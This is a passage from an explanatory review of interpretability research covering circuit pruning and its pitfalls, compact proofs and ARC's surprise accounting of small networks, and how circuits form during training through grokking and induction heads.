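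Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training. Most of these tests set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, so we don't know how often the original circuits have the same faults. The bracket circuit does have independent support, because it led to correct predictions about the full model.

### How the details of pruning change the size

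In Drori's experiments, setting ablated nodes to zero usually gave much smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. The pronoun task, for example, took about 10 nodes with zeros and around 100 with averages. Drori chose zeros early on for this reason, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful.

Replacing each removed node with values drawn at random from the training data (resampling) is stricter still, because the circuit can't rely on the removed nodes staying constant. Gao and colleagues found this criterion much harder to satisfy in early tests. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zero ablation and resampling give completely conflicting results for the same neurons in pretrained language models.

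Replacing an activation with its value from a closely matched input can hide part of a circuit. In the variable-type task, paired inputs use the same variable name and differ only in the variable's type. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so the heads that copy the name appear unnecessary. Gao and colleagues found that this kind of test easily gave good scores but unsatisfying circuits.

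Layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, can also make a circuit look smaller than it should. Suppose the full model writes 2 units in the direction of the right answer, and the whole vector has length 20. After division, the signal is 0.1. If a pruned circuit writes only 0.5 units but the whole vector has shrunk to length 1, the signal is 0.5, which is five times as strong even though the circuit writes a quarter as much.

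Drori prevented this by making the pruned model normalize its activations with the same divisors as the full model. The change made the circuits much larger. They generalized better to same-gender pairs in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so normalization is not the only cause of the problem.

Drori mainly suggests finding a good measure of faithfulness, building it into the pruning method, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits. Causal scrubbing, which tests whether activations that should mean the same thing are interchangeable, is one candidate, but it may be too strict. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass it.

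Another remedy is to vary which components are removed. Turner and colleagues describe a family of methods that estimate a component's importance by removing random sets of components, instead of everything outside one fixed circuit. If a circuit has to work with many different sets removed, it can't depend on one combination of removals whose effects happen to cancel out.

### Interference in dense models

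Dense models may have large circuits partly because many of their connections are side effects of superposition. If a model represents thousands of features in a vector with only a few hundred entries, it can't set the connection between each pair of features separately, so strengthening a useful connection also changes others. Turner and colleagues call the connections that result from superposition "interference weights" if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

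They looked for such weights in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. Its residual stream has only 256 entries for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They rewrote the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million weights. They then measured how much each weight changes the model's predictions and, for a sample of weights, whether removing it makes the predictions better or worse.

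A large weight is not always important. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" favors "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight does little damage because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it.

This may help explain why the pruned circuits of dense models are large. If some components are needed to cancel unwanted signals, pruning must either keep those components or also remove the sources of the signals.

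But interference explains only part of the density. Turner and colleagues found that removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But nearly half of the weights in their sample were helpful on average, and performance was much worse when they kept only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters. They suspect that a different choice of features would allow a sparser description.

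Removing weights after ordinary training doesn't necessarily give small circuits either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) compares an image-recognition transformer before and after pruning 70% of its weights. After pruning, the circuits for recognizing particular classes took up a larger share of the model's nodes, by an average of 1.5 or 3.8 percentage points depending on the pruning method. Gao and colleagues' models probably have small circuits because they were trained under the limit on nonzero weights, not just because many of their weights are zero.

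To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents the same information, but not that it uses an equally small circuit.

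### Finding the smallest circuit

Finding the smallest circuit would be hard even with a perfect measure of faithfulness. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the problem are intractable even for plain MLPs, and that finding approximate answers is often intractable too.

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a network has five neurons and is tested on six inputs. It answers an input correctly if at least one active neuron handles that input.

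| Neuron | Inputs it handles |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 1, 4 |
| D | 2, 5 |
| E | 3, 6 |

Suppose a network has five neurons, and it can do the task with either A and B alone or C, D and E alone. A search that removes A and then B has to stop there, because the network now needs all three remaining neurons, so it misses the two-neuron circuit. We can try every combination of five neurons, but not of thousands. Finding the smallest circuit is a set cover problem, which is NP-hard, so most theorists believe no efficient method works in every case. Some real networks may still be easier to prune.

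The example also has two circuits, {A, B} and {C, D, E}, that share no neurons but behave identically on all six inputs. Real networks can have many such alternative circuits. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a study of small MLPs trained on Boolean functions found several circuits that make no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that fit the same network. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* attributes this line of work to Méloux and colleagues. The networks were small enough to check every candidate, and the number of valid explanations rose steeply with network size.

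*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a general reason for this and proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. A model with 40 edges has about a trillion subsets of them. If their outputs all fall within a limited range, many subsets must produce nearly the same output. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, small differences in output don't change the prediction.

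Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that varying the inputs to a circuit search can produce circuits that have different components but are interchangeable. Drori's circuits for the simplified indirect-object task were not interchangeable, since some failed on same-gender pairs despite meeting the same loss target. To tell whether circuits are interchangeable, researchers have to compare them on inputs not used for pruning.

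Even if several circuits work, the minimum size is a single number for a given model, task, ablation and target. A published circuit gives an upper bound on that number, since a better search might find a smaller circuit. Neither number has to match the size of the mechanism the full model uses. Redundant parts can make that mechanism larger than the smallest working circuit, and pruning can find a small circuit for a behavior the model never learned, as the nonsense task shows.

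## Proofs and estimates that test how much a circuit explains

A pruned circuit can match a model's answers without showing how the full model produces them. For a stricter test, researchers can use their description of a circuit to prove how accurate the model is, without running it on every input. If the description is right and complete, the proof should be short, so its length measures the size of the explanation. Like the size of a pruned circuit, this length describes only one trained model. It is only an upper bound on the explanation's size, since someone may find a shorter proof.

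### Proving that a model finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives such proofs for 151 one-layer transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so in the list 5, 40, 12, 41, about three quarters of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one random list in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

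Two proofs about the model's accuracy require no understanding of how it works. One runs the model on all 16.8 million possible lists, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. The other takes no computation and proves only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, nearly all of which fall between these extremes.

The most successful of these uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Take the list 12, 50, 7, 30, where the model has to answer 50. The 12 and the 7 can both pull the average away from 50, but a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse of them alone. If the model answers correctly for both 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30, it must also be right about the original list. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. The number of cases grows with the cube of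 the vocabulary size, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

Shorter proofs simplify the model further. Some treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case, and some replace the table of attention scores with its largest component, which depends only on the size of the number attended to.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Free numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
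| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the model's behavior fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. By this measure, the explanations are tiny compared with a table of all the model's outputs, but not compared with the model itself, which has only 8,320 weights.

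### Why short proofs give loose bounds

A model's accuracy doesn't depend on which proof we use, so the guarantees fall because of what the proofs leave out. A proof's guarantee has to hold even if everything the proof leaves out behaves in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that replaces each unexplained part with its most harmful possible value, instead of zero or an average.

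A proof's lower bound can be far too low if it assumes the worst case for each part of a model separately. Suppose one part contributes y to the right answer's score and another contributes 10 − y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by regrouping terms that vary together. In the sub-cubic proof, this raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

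Regrouping works only when someone knows how the parts vary together. Much of what remains after the main pattern in a weight matrix looks like noise. If 100 small errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to use the worst case of 100 unless it includes an argument that they cancel. Attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst case for how the remaining errors combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem should get worse in deeper networks, which have more places for errors to combine.

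### Testing rival explanations

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a model's mechanism for both accuracy and simplicity. Yip and colleagues applied the method to an MLP, using their account of modular addition as numerical integration. They proved upper bounds on the relative error of 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency, roughly 10 to 16 times the actual error.

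Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to test the two earlier accounts of how networks combine shuffles of five objects. In one account, networks multiply matrices, and in the other they check cosets (sets of shuffles that share a property). They trained 100 networks, each with one hidden layer and no attention. Proofs based on the coset account gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The matrix account doesn't specify how the neurons do the multiplication, and it didn't lead to a useful proof either.

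In their own account, each group of neurons uses a small set of vectors that every shuffle only rearranges. For the four-by-four matrices that these networks usually learn, the set has five vectors. The circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so the smallest complete version has 25 neurons. Another representation also uses four-by-four matrices but needs at least ten vectors, and therefore 100 neurons, which explains why networks learn it much less often. Trained networks often use several neurons per pair, which may be why the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied had 119 neurons for the more common representation.

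To turn this account into a proof, Wu and colleagues build an idealized network that follows it exactly. This network is so symmetric that a single run gives the margin between the right answer's score and the next highest score for all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. They then bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right.

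The proof takes 0.75 seconds on average, while checking every pair takes 2.20 seconds. It guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, but guarantees nothing for about half of them. On inspection, 45 networks did not fit the account, for instance because they lacked neurons for some pairs. For the other 55, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%.

The failed proofs therefore exposed real gaps in the explanation. Ablation-style experiments were less able to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments behind the coset account on a network that it can't describe, the results still supported the account. But a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because researchers have to choose how to turn an informal description into a proof, and the proof they choose may be needlessly pessimistic. The coset account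 describes real properties of the neurons, even though the proof based on it gives a lower bound of 0% on accuracy.

Proofs about large language models are much more limited. *BlockCert* (2025) presents certificates for individual blocks of such models, but its bound for a whole model relies on errors measured on sample inputs and on assumptions about how much each block can amplify them. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that a pruned circuit keeps working across a continuous range of inputs and replacement values, which doesn't establish how accurate the model is.

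### From proofs to estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes estimating a model's accuracy instead. The estimate assumes that leftover errors are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Similarly, we might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the models that find the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees did.

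ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting. The total surprise, in bits, is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we have it. The explanation adds one bit for each yes-or-no fact it takes from the network that was equally likely to be true or false. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the behavior still is, given those facts.

ARC illustrates this with an eight-input Boolean circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. It has two halves with the same layout, joined by a final gate.

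| Facts noticed | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate gives TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the first fact removes more than half of the surprise. The last fact, that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, completes the explanation because one of them must then be TRUE.

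ARC counts an explanation as full understanding of a network if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that produced the network, with both measured in bits. If training had to pick out one network in a million, for example, that is about 20 bits of selection. Both numbers are hard to determine in practice. In the discussion of *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a researcher involved in the work calls much of the accounting "somewhat ambiguous or informal".

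ARC's other test compares an estimate based on a model's structure with one from random sampling. Running the model on random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy that improves with the number of runs. For a model that is 95.3% accurate, 10,000 runs typically give an answer within about 0.2 percentage points. The structural estimate passes if its mean squared error is no higher than that of sampling for the same amount of computation. To keep a method from passing by luck, ARC suggests averaging its error over many noisy copies of the model.

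The estimate must be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, this means the estimate may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a network that outputs 1 on 100 tested inputs, when the only available explanation predicts an average of 0. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep the prediction of 0 for the rest, until someone gave a structural reason to change it.

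### Ten parameters and 40 bits

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, for testing explanations of this kind. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The collection includes transformers, but the three networks that ARC analyzes in detail are all recurrent. Each reads a list one number at a time, updates its hidden neurons after each number, and outputs the position of the second-largest number.

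The smallest of the three has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. A hand-built version always does this correctly. After it reads both numbers, one neuron holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and the other holds the amount by which the first exceeds the second, with negative amounts set to zero. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the network picks the first position.

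The trained network is slightly less exact and makes about one error in 13,000. For inputs x₀ and x₁, the second position's score minus the first's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive and constant within each of six regions of the input space. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. The other two regions contain the inputs where x₀ and x₁ are nearly equal, so the coefficients there must be almost equal.

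| Fact checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between hidden neurons is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| The coefficients match to within about 1 part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

A match to within 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits because 2,048 is 2¹¹. ARC can calculate the error rate almost exactly from the size of the mismatch, so hardly any surprise remains. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to detect such rare errors.

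ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of selection in training, so it counts the network as fully understood. The amount of selection cannot exceed the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32.

ARC analyzed a 32-parameter network that has four neurons, reads three numbers, and is 98.5% accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The analysis also led to a hand-built version that is 99.99% accurate. Checking every region won't work for much larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps.

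### The 432-parameter network

The third network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. ARC found a group of five neurons that receive little input from the others and track maximums. The table shows their approximate values after the network has read 2, 7, 3 and 5.

| Neuron | What it holds | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the largest number before the latest one | 7 |
| 4 | how far the latest number exceeds that | 0 |
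| 7 | the largest number so far, minus the latest | 2 |
| 6 | the same, but ignoring the second-to-last number (3) | 2 |
| 1 | the same, but ignoring the third-to-last number (7) | 0 |

Ignoring the 3 doesn't change the maximum, but ignoring the 7 lowers it to 5, which is the second-largest number. A network that calculated the maximum ten times, ignoring a different position each time, would therefore have enough information to solve the task. ARC built one by hand with 22 hidden neurons, and it is 99% accurate.

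The trained network has too few neurons to use the same design in full. Most of its other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC couldn't match most of the network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. Even the description of the five neurons in the table is approximate, and its errors grow as the neurons get more complex.

Training can thus find a more compact network than a tidy hand-built design, with 16 neurons instead of 22, or 432 weights instead of 726 in this architecture. But the trained network makes almost five times as many errors as the hand-built one, and a fair comparison would require equal accuracy. The hand-built network was also not designed to be as small as possible. For addition, by contrast, the hand-set models are much smaller than the trained ones.

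### The open challenge

ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. Nobody appears to have succeeded. Keane, a reader who took up the challenge, found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy, and that the network becomes 100% accurate if all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Keane also rewrote the network's calculation as a series of linear steps, but wasn't sure that this met ARC's requirements.

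ARC hasn't announced a solution in its later posts either. It has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random MLPs, where its methods already do better than sampling. Random networks are easier because they contain no learned structure. In mid-2026, an ARC researcher wrote that the group didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem involving learned structure. ARC expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

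### Whether the standard is too strict

Arguably, these tests are stricter than most uses of interpretability require. Gao and colleagues used their simplified bracket circuit to predict correctly that a language model would fail on long nested lists, although nobody had used the circuit to calculate the model's accuracy. We also know how the models that find the largest of four numbers work, even though the shorter proofs guarantee only about 70% accuracy.

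The tests are strict partly because they focus on accuracy. Accuracy depends on how often a model fails, and its failures often come from small departures from the main mechanism. Someone can therefore understand how the 432-parameter network gets most answers right without knowing whether it fails on 3% or 7% of lists. Sampling is also a very strong baseline, since running such a small network 10,000 times takes very little compute.

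The case for a strict test is stronger when failures are extremely rare. ARC wants to estimate the chance that an AI system will do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knew the three conditions, and knew they were independent, could estimate each probability separately with about three million runs in total. But a partial description of the mechanism might miss a dependence between the conditions and make the estimate far too low.

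However, an explanation can pass ARC's tests without helping people understand the model. ARC expects that explanations of real networks may be as large and as hard for people to read as the networks themselves, and that an algorithm would use them to produce the estimates. If a researcher's short description of a circuit fails these tests, that suggests something is missing, but it doesn't show that the parts described are wrong.

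## Training runs: how circuits form and whether they shrink

Pruning and proofs both start from a finished network. Researchers can also save copies of a network during training and check how much of the final circuit each copy contains, which shows how the circuit forms and whether further training makes it smaller. "Smaller" can mean that the weights shrink, that fewer components perform the task, or that the procedure takes less space to describe, and training doesn't encourage all three equally.

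### Three phases of grokking

The network for addition mod 113 that Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered learned its training sums early. It got most unseen sums wrong for roughly the first 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and then its accuracy on those sums jumped to nearly 100%. The general method may not have appeared as suddenly as the jump in accuracy suggests.

Nanda and colleagues knew that the finished network computes with waves of five key frequencies, so they could look for those frequencies in earlier copies. They used two measures:

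- For the *restricted loss*, they kept only the key frequencies in the network's output scores and deleted the rest. This loss is low if the wave calculation can already do the task by itself.
- For the *excluded loss*, they deleted the key frequencies and kept the rest. They measured this on the training sums, so it is low if the network can still answer them from memory.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
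|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The general circuit forms during the long stretch when test accuracy hardly moves. Memorization still adds wrong scores for unseen sums, and test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when training removes them. The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. Cleanup also concentrates the weights on fewer frequencies. Without weight decay or some other penalty, these networks did not grok at all.

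Both measures require knowing the finished circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies of the model. The measures explain a jump after the fact, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when it would come.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

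Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch from memorizing to generalizing by comparing the efficiency of the two circuits. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits with a small norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by raising the right answers' logits, but that takes larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. If two circuits both fit the data, training should therefore strengthen the more efficient one and weaken the other.

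A general circuit already handles any example we might add to the training data, so its efficiency doesn't depend on the amount of data. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow. Memorization should therefore be more efficient when there are very few examples, and the general circuit should be more efficient above some critical dataset size.

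Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers. They trained some networks on random answers, so that these would only memorize, and others on large datasets, so that these would use almost only the general circuit. In the second group, they checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from waves. To produce the same logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm when trained on more data, while the general ones did not.

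Efficiency alone doesn't explain the delay, because an efficient circuit could dominate from the start. The general circuit must also be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed that these conditions are enough to produce the delay in a simulation with two lookup tables, one general and one memorized. The strength of each table is the product of two numbers, so the gradient on one number is proportional to the other. They started both products at zero, with the second number at 0.005 for the general table and 1 for the memorized one. The general table grew slowly at first, then replaced the memorized one, as in grokking. Test loss fell along with training loss when both tables learned equally fast, and never fell when the general table had the higher norm. What makes general circuits slow to learn in real networks is still unclear.

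The theory also predicted that grokking could be reversed. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned addition from all 12,769 sums and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums fell almost to zero, although the networks still got every training sum right. They call this ungrokking. Accuracy dropped sharply below a certain dataset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. The theory predicts this too, since stronger weight decay penalizes both circuits. Ungrokking also occurred on many of the nine other tasks they tested.

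Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums. This result is consistent with the theory but doesn't necessarily follow from it. Other runs had middling accuracy for a long time before they generalized fully. One run with 1,532 sums stayed at about 55% accuracy for 10 million epochs, then reached 100% as its norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that it had found a more efficient general circuit. If so, weight decay continues to favor more efficient general circuits after the first one appears.

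The critical size depends on the weights from which training starts. Networks that started from the general solution kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. On small datasets, the networks that started from the general solution also ended with lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had missed a better solution that the same network could represent.

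The theory also relies on weight decay, though other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker effect.

### Removing the expensive option

If memorization persists because a network can use large values to sustain it, limiting those values should shorten the delay before generalization. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, rescaled the vectors in the residual stream to length 1 throughout the network and also limited the size of the output scores. On addition and multiplication mod 113, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose together from the start. Forcing attention to be uniform also removed the delay.

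Neither change helps in general. When trained to combine shuffles of five objects, networks with the rescaled residual stream learned the training examples perfectly but never generalized within the time allowed. The restriction suits modular arithmetic because points on a circle all have the same length, but Yildirim argues that it doesn't suit the cosets that networks seem to use for shuffles.

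Yildirim also cites a 2026 result by Truong and colleagues, in which the delay is proportional to

(1/γ) × log(‖θ_mem‖² / ‖θ_post‖²).

Here ‖θ_mem‖ is the norm of the weights after memorization, ‖θ_post‖ is their norm after generalization, and γ is the rate at which weight decay shrinks them. The logarithm appears because weight decay shrinks the weights by a roughly constant fraction at each step. If both solutions have the same norm, the predicted delay is zero, which fits Yildirim's results on modular arithmetic.

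### A few neurons take over

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) counts neurons instead of measuring the total norm. It studies a network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, not a transformer. The input is 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply.

To find the active part of the network, or pruned circuit, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons until the predictions changed, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. The active part shrank by orders of magnitude when the network grokked, ending with six neurons in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

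The neurons that ended up in the active part had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before the jump. Then their norms grew rapidly while the rest decayed. So a network's total norm can fall while the circuit that performs the task gets stronger.

Before grokking modular addition, a small transformer trained by Merrill and colleagues had apparently already learned that a + b equals b + a. Its accuracy on unseen sums matched the share of those sums whose reversed version was in the training data. So, at least for modular addition, the network's earlier method wasn't pure memorization.

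Eight neurons are enough to detect each of the eight combinations of three inputs separately, and Merrill and colleagues found a variant that needs only six. They suspect that the trained networks use one of these methods. But four neurons are enough. If X is the sum of the three inputs, the network can output

1 + 2 ReLU(X − 1) − ReLU(X + 1) − ReLU(−X − 1),

where a neuron with a constant value supplies the 1. For X = 3, 1, −1 and −3, the output is 1, −1, 1 and −1, which is always the right product. None of the five runs found this solution. Training made the active part very small, but it stopped at one and a half to two times the size of a solution the network could have used.

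### How induction heads form

Memorization hides the general circuit in modular addition, but induction circuits also seem to appear suddenly, even though induction tasks can leave nothing to memorize. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why. They trained a two-layer transformer without MLPs on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to read them from the input.

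The network first learned to choose between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then rose quickly to 99.99% as the network's induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which the output is a product of several factors. Suppose the output should be 1 and is the product of three numbers, each starting at 0.1. The gradient on any one of them is proportional to the product of the other two, so it starts at about 0.01. If the other two were already 1, it would be about 0.9. Each factor therefore changes slowly until the others have grown, and then they all speed up together.

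To find the factors in the real network, they held parts of the computation fixed in their correct form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest.

| Part supplied from the start | What the loss did |
|---|---|
| None | stayed flat, then dropped over about 200,000 steps |
| The first layer's attention to the previous token | much the same |
| The whole first layer | dropped over about 75,000 steps |
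| Copying the label to the output | had a short plateau, then dropped within about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | fell almost smoothly |
| Everything except copying | fell smoothly |

This points to three interacting parts: marking each token with the one before it (in the first layer), matching the query to that mark, and copying the label. Earlier work had concentrated on the first two. Each part responds to different features of the data, with more character classes delaying the matching and more labels delaying the copying. Because Singh and colleagues intervened during training, their evidence is stronger than a record of when each head appeared.

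In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) tracked how induction circuits form during training in many networks. Their tokens are random vectors. The last token is correlated with a single earlier one, and the network has to output the token that followed that earlier one. During training, the loss stays flat, drops sharply and then levels off. Scores for the previous-token head and the induction head stay near chance until the drop, then rise together almost to their maximum. The previous-token head always forms in an earlier layer than the induction head. This pattern held for every network that solved the task, in tests that included networks with 2 to 32 layers and inputs of up to 1,024 tokens.

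The circuit can also transfer to other data. Gonon and colleagues froze a trained network's internal layers and retrained only its input and output layers on handwritten characters. The network reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch.

Training often produces a larger induction circuit than the task requires. In Singh and colleagues' network, several of the eight second-layer heads became strong induction heads. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy alone, but the other seven together did about as well without it. Removing any one of those seven had almost no effect. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and the induction heads took input from overlapping combinations of them.

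The extra heads seem to speed up training. When Singh and colleagues allowed only one head in the second layer from the start, the network still learned the task, regardless of which head they chose, but took longer. The network trained with all its heads kept the extra ones after it had learned the task.

### Structure that predates training

Some of what a circuit needs may exist before training starts. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, kept the internal weights of two-layer transformers at their random initial values. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and positions into vectors, and the output layer, which turns the final vector into scores. The table shows median test accuracy over ten runs.

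| Task | Random layers, width 1,024 | Random layers, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding 10-digit numbers, units first | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

The random networks' solutions look similar to known circuits. On the marker task, one random network had attention patterns like those of the induction circuit, even though its attention weights were never trained. On modular addition, the embeddings formed circles, and Zhong and Andreas found evidence of a Clock-like method.

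The model still reached 100% accuracy on the bracket task when both its position embeddings and its internal layers were random. Because the task has only four tokens, this left about 8,000 trained parameters, compared with roughly 25 million random ones in the internal layers.

Zhong and Andreas conclude that a random network already contains versions of these circuits, and that training the embeddings finds an encoding that uses them. Each solution uses few dimensions but is spread across many neurons. In the random networks for modular addition, ten directions accounted for 73% of the variation in the embeddings, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%. Removing neurons one at a time would therefore probably not reveal how small the computation is.

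Training the embeddings of a random network works less well when the computation needs more dimensions. Zhong and Andreas trained random networks up to 512 wide in this way to imitate other small random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then 32. Random layers are also poor at storing facts. On a table of arbitrary associations, a random network memorized 4.5% of the entries, while a fully trained one memorized 80.5%.

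It is less clear that the random layers contain ready-made algorithms. Training supplied the embeddings, and embeddings that place numbers on a circle already hold much of the method for modular addition. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that even if the embeddings and output layer are random too, a suitable prompt can make a transformer compute a standard kind of weighted average, which can approximate a wide range of functions. A wide random network may simply be flexible enough that someone can find an encoding for many different tasks. Zhong and Andreas leave open whether full training develops these early circuits or builds new ones.

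Full training clearly helps when a network is narrow. With 16 dimensions, a fully trained network adds mod 199 almost perfectly, while a random one does little better than guessing.

### Does training favour the smallest circuit?

There is good evidence that training reduces the weight norm. Weight decay penalizes the norm directly, the norm falls during cleanup, and the theory based on the norm correctly predicted ungrokking. But a circuit with a low norm can still have many components.

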